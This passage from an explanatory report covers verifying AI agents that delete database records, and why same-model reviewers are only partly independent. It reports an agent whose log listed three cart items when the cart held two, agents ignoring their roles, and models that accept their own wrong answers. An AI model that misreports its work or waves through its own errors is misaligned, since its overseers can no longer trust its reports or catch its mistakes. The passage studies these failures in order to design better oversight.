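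Changes to the request need a new confirmation too. If the manager later adds, "Do the suppliers as well," the agent shouldn't assume that the rule for customers applies to suppliers, because a supplier that hasn't sent anything since 2020 may still have a contract.

#### Checking the records themselves

After the deletion, the manager should check the database and not just the agent's report. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant had an agent order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

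Even if an agent explains a task correctly, it may not do it correctly. In Li and colleagues' freelance software tasks, there were requirements that a model explained correctly but whose tests its software failed. These made up between 6.1% and 7.8% of the requirements, depending on the model.

A quick check is to count the customers left in the database, which should be 26,255, but the total would be the same if the agent had deleted 4,812 of the wrong ones. A better check compares the records before and after the deletion, as Ji and colleagues did to score their agents, and matches the deleted customers' numbers against the approved list. Someone else, or a program that the agent can't change, should run the comparison.

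### When one agent instructs another

A large clean-up may involve several agents, with one choosing the records and another deleting them. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, and there may be nobody listening for mistakes. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven multi-agent systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure, grouped into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the work. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, covering 150 tasks and five systems. Some agents ignored their task or role, and the researchers found that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problems.

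These numbers show how many ways such a system can fail, but not how often a handover goes wrong. The newer classification in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. Researchers would also need to count misunderstandings in successful runs to estimate how risky a handover is.

Another agent can check the instruction, but if it runs the same model, the check is only partly independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews of the same work and found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46%. If each review finds 100 problems, a second review by the same model adds about 31 new ones, and a review by a different model adds 37 to 46. A different model is therefore somewhat better, but the two still miss many of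 the same problems.

Sharing a model matters more when the first copy has made a mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. Medical images differ greatly from customer records, but a second copy could easily find the first copy's reading of "old" natural for the same reason the first copy chose it.

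What the checker is asked also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?*, models detected 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for, with the same rate of false alarms. An agent that checks a deletion plan should therefore get a specific question, such as which customers the plan should protect but doesn't mention.

The checker should also work from the manager's original words, because it can't find a mistake in the first agent's summary if the summary is all it has. The software could have each agent list the customers it would delete and then compare the lists, instead of asking the checker whether the plan looks right. If one agent uses the date of the last order and the other uses the date the customer joined, the lists will differ, and the software can ask the manager which she meant. If both make the same wrong guess, the lists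 will match, and only the manager can catch the mistake.
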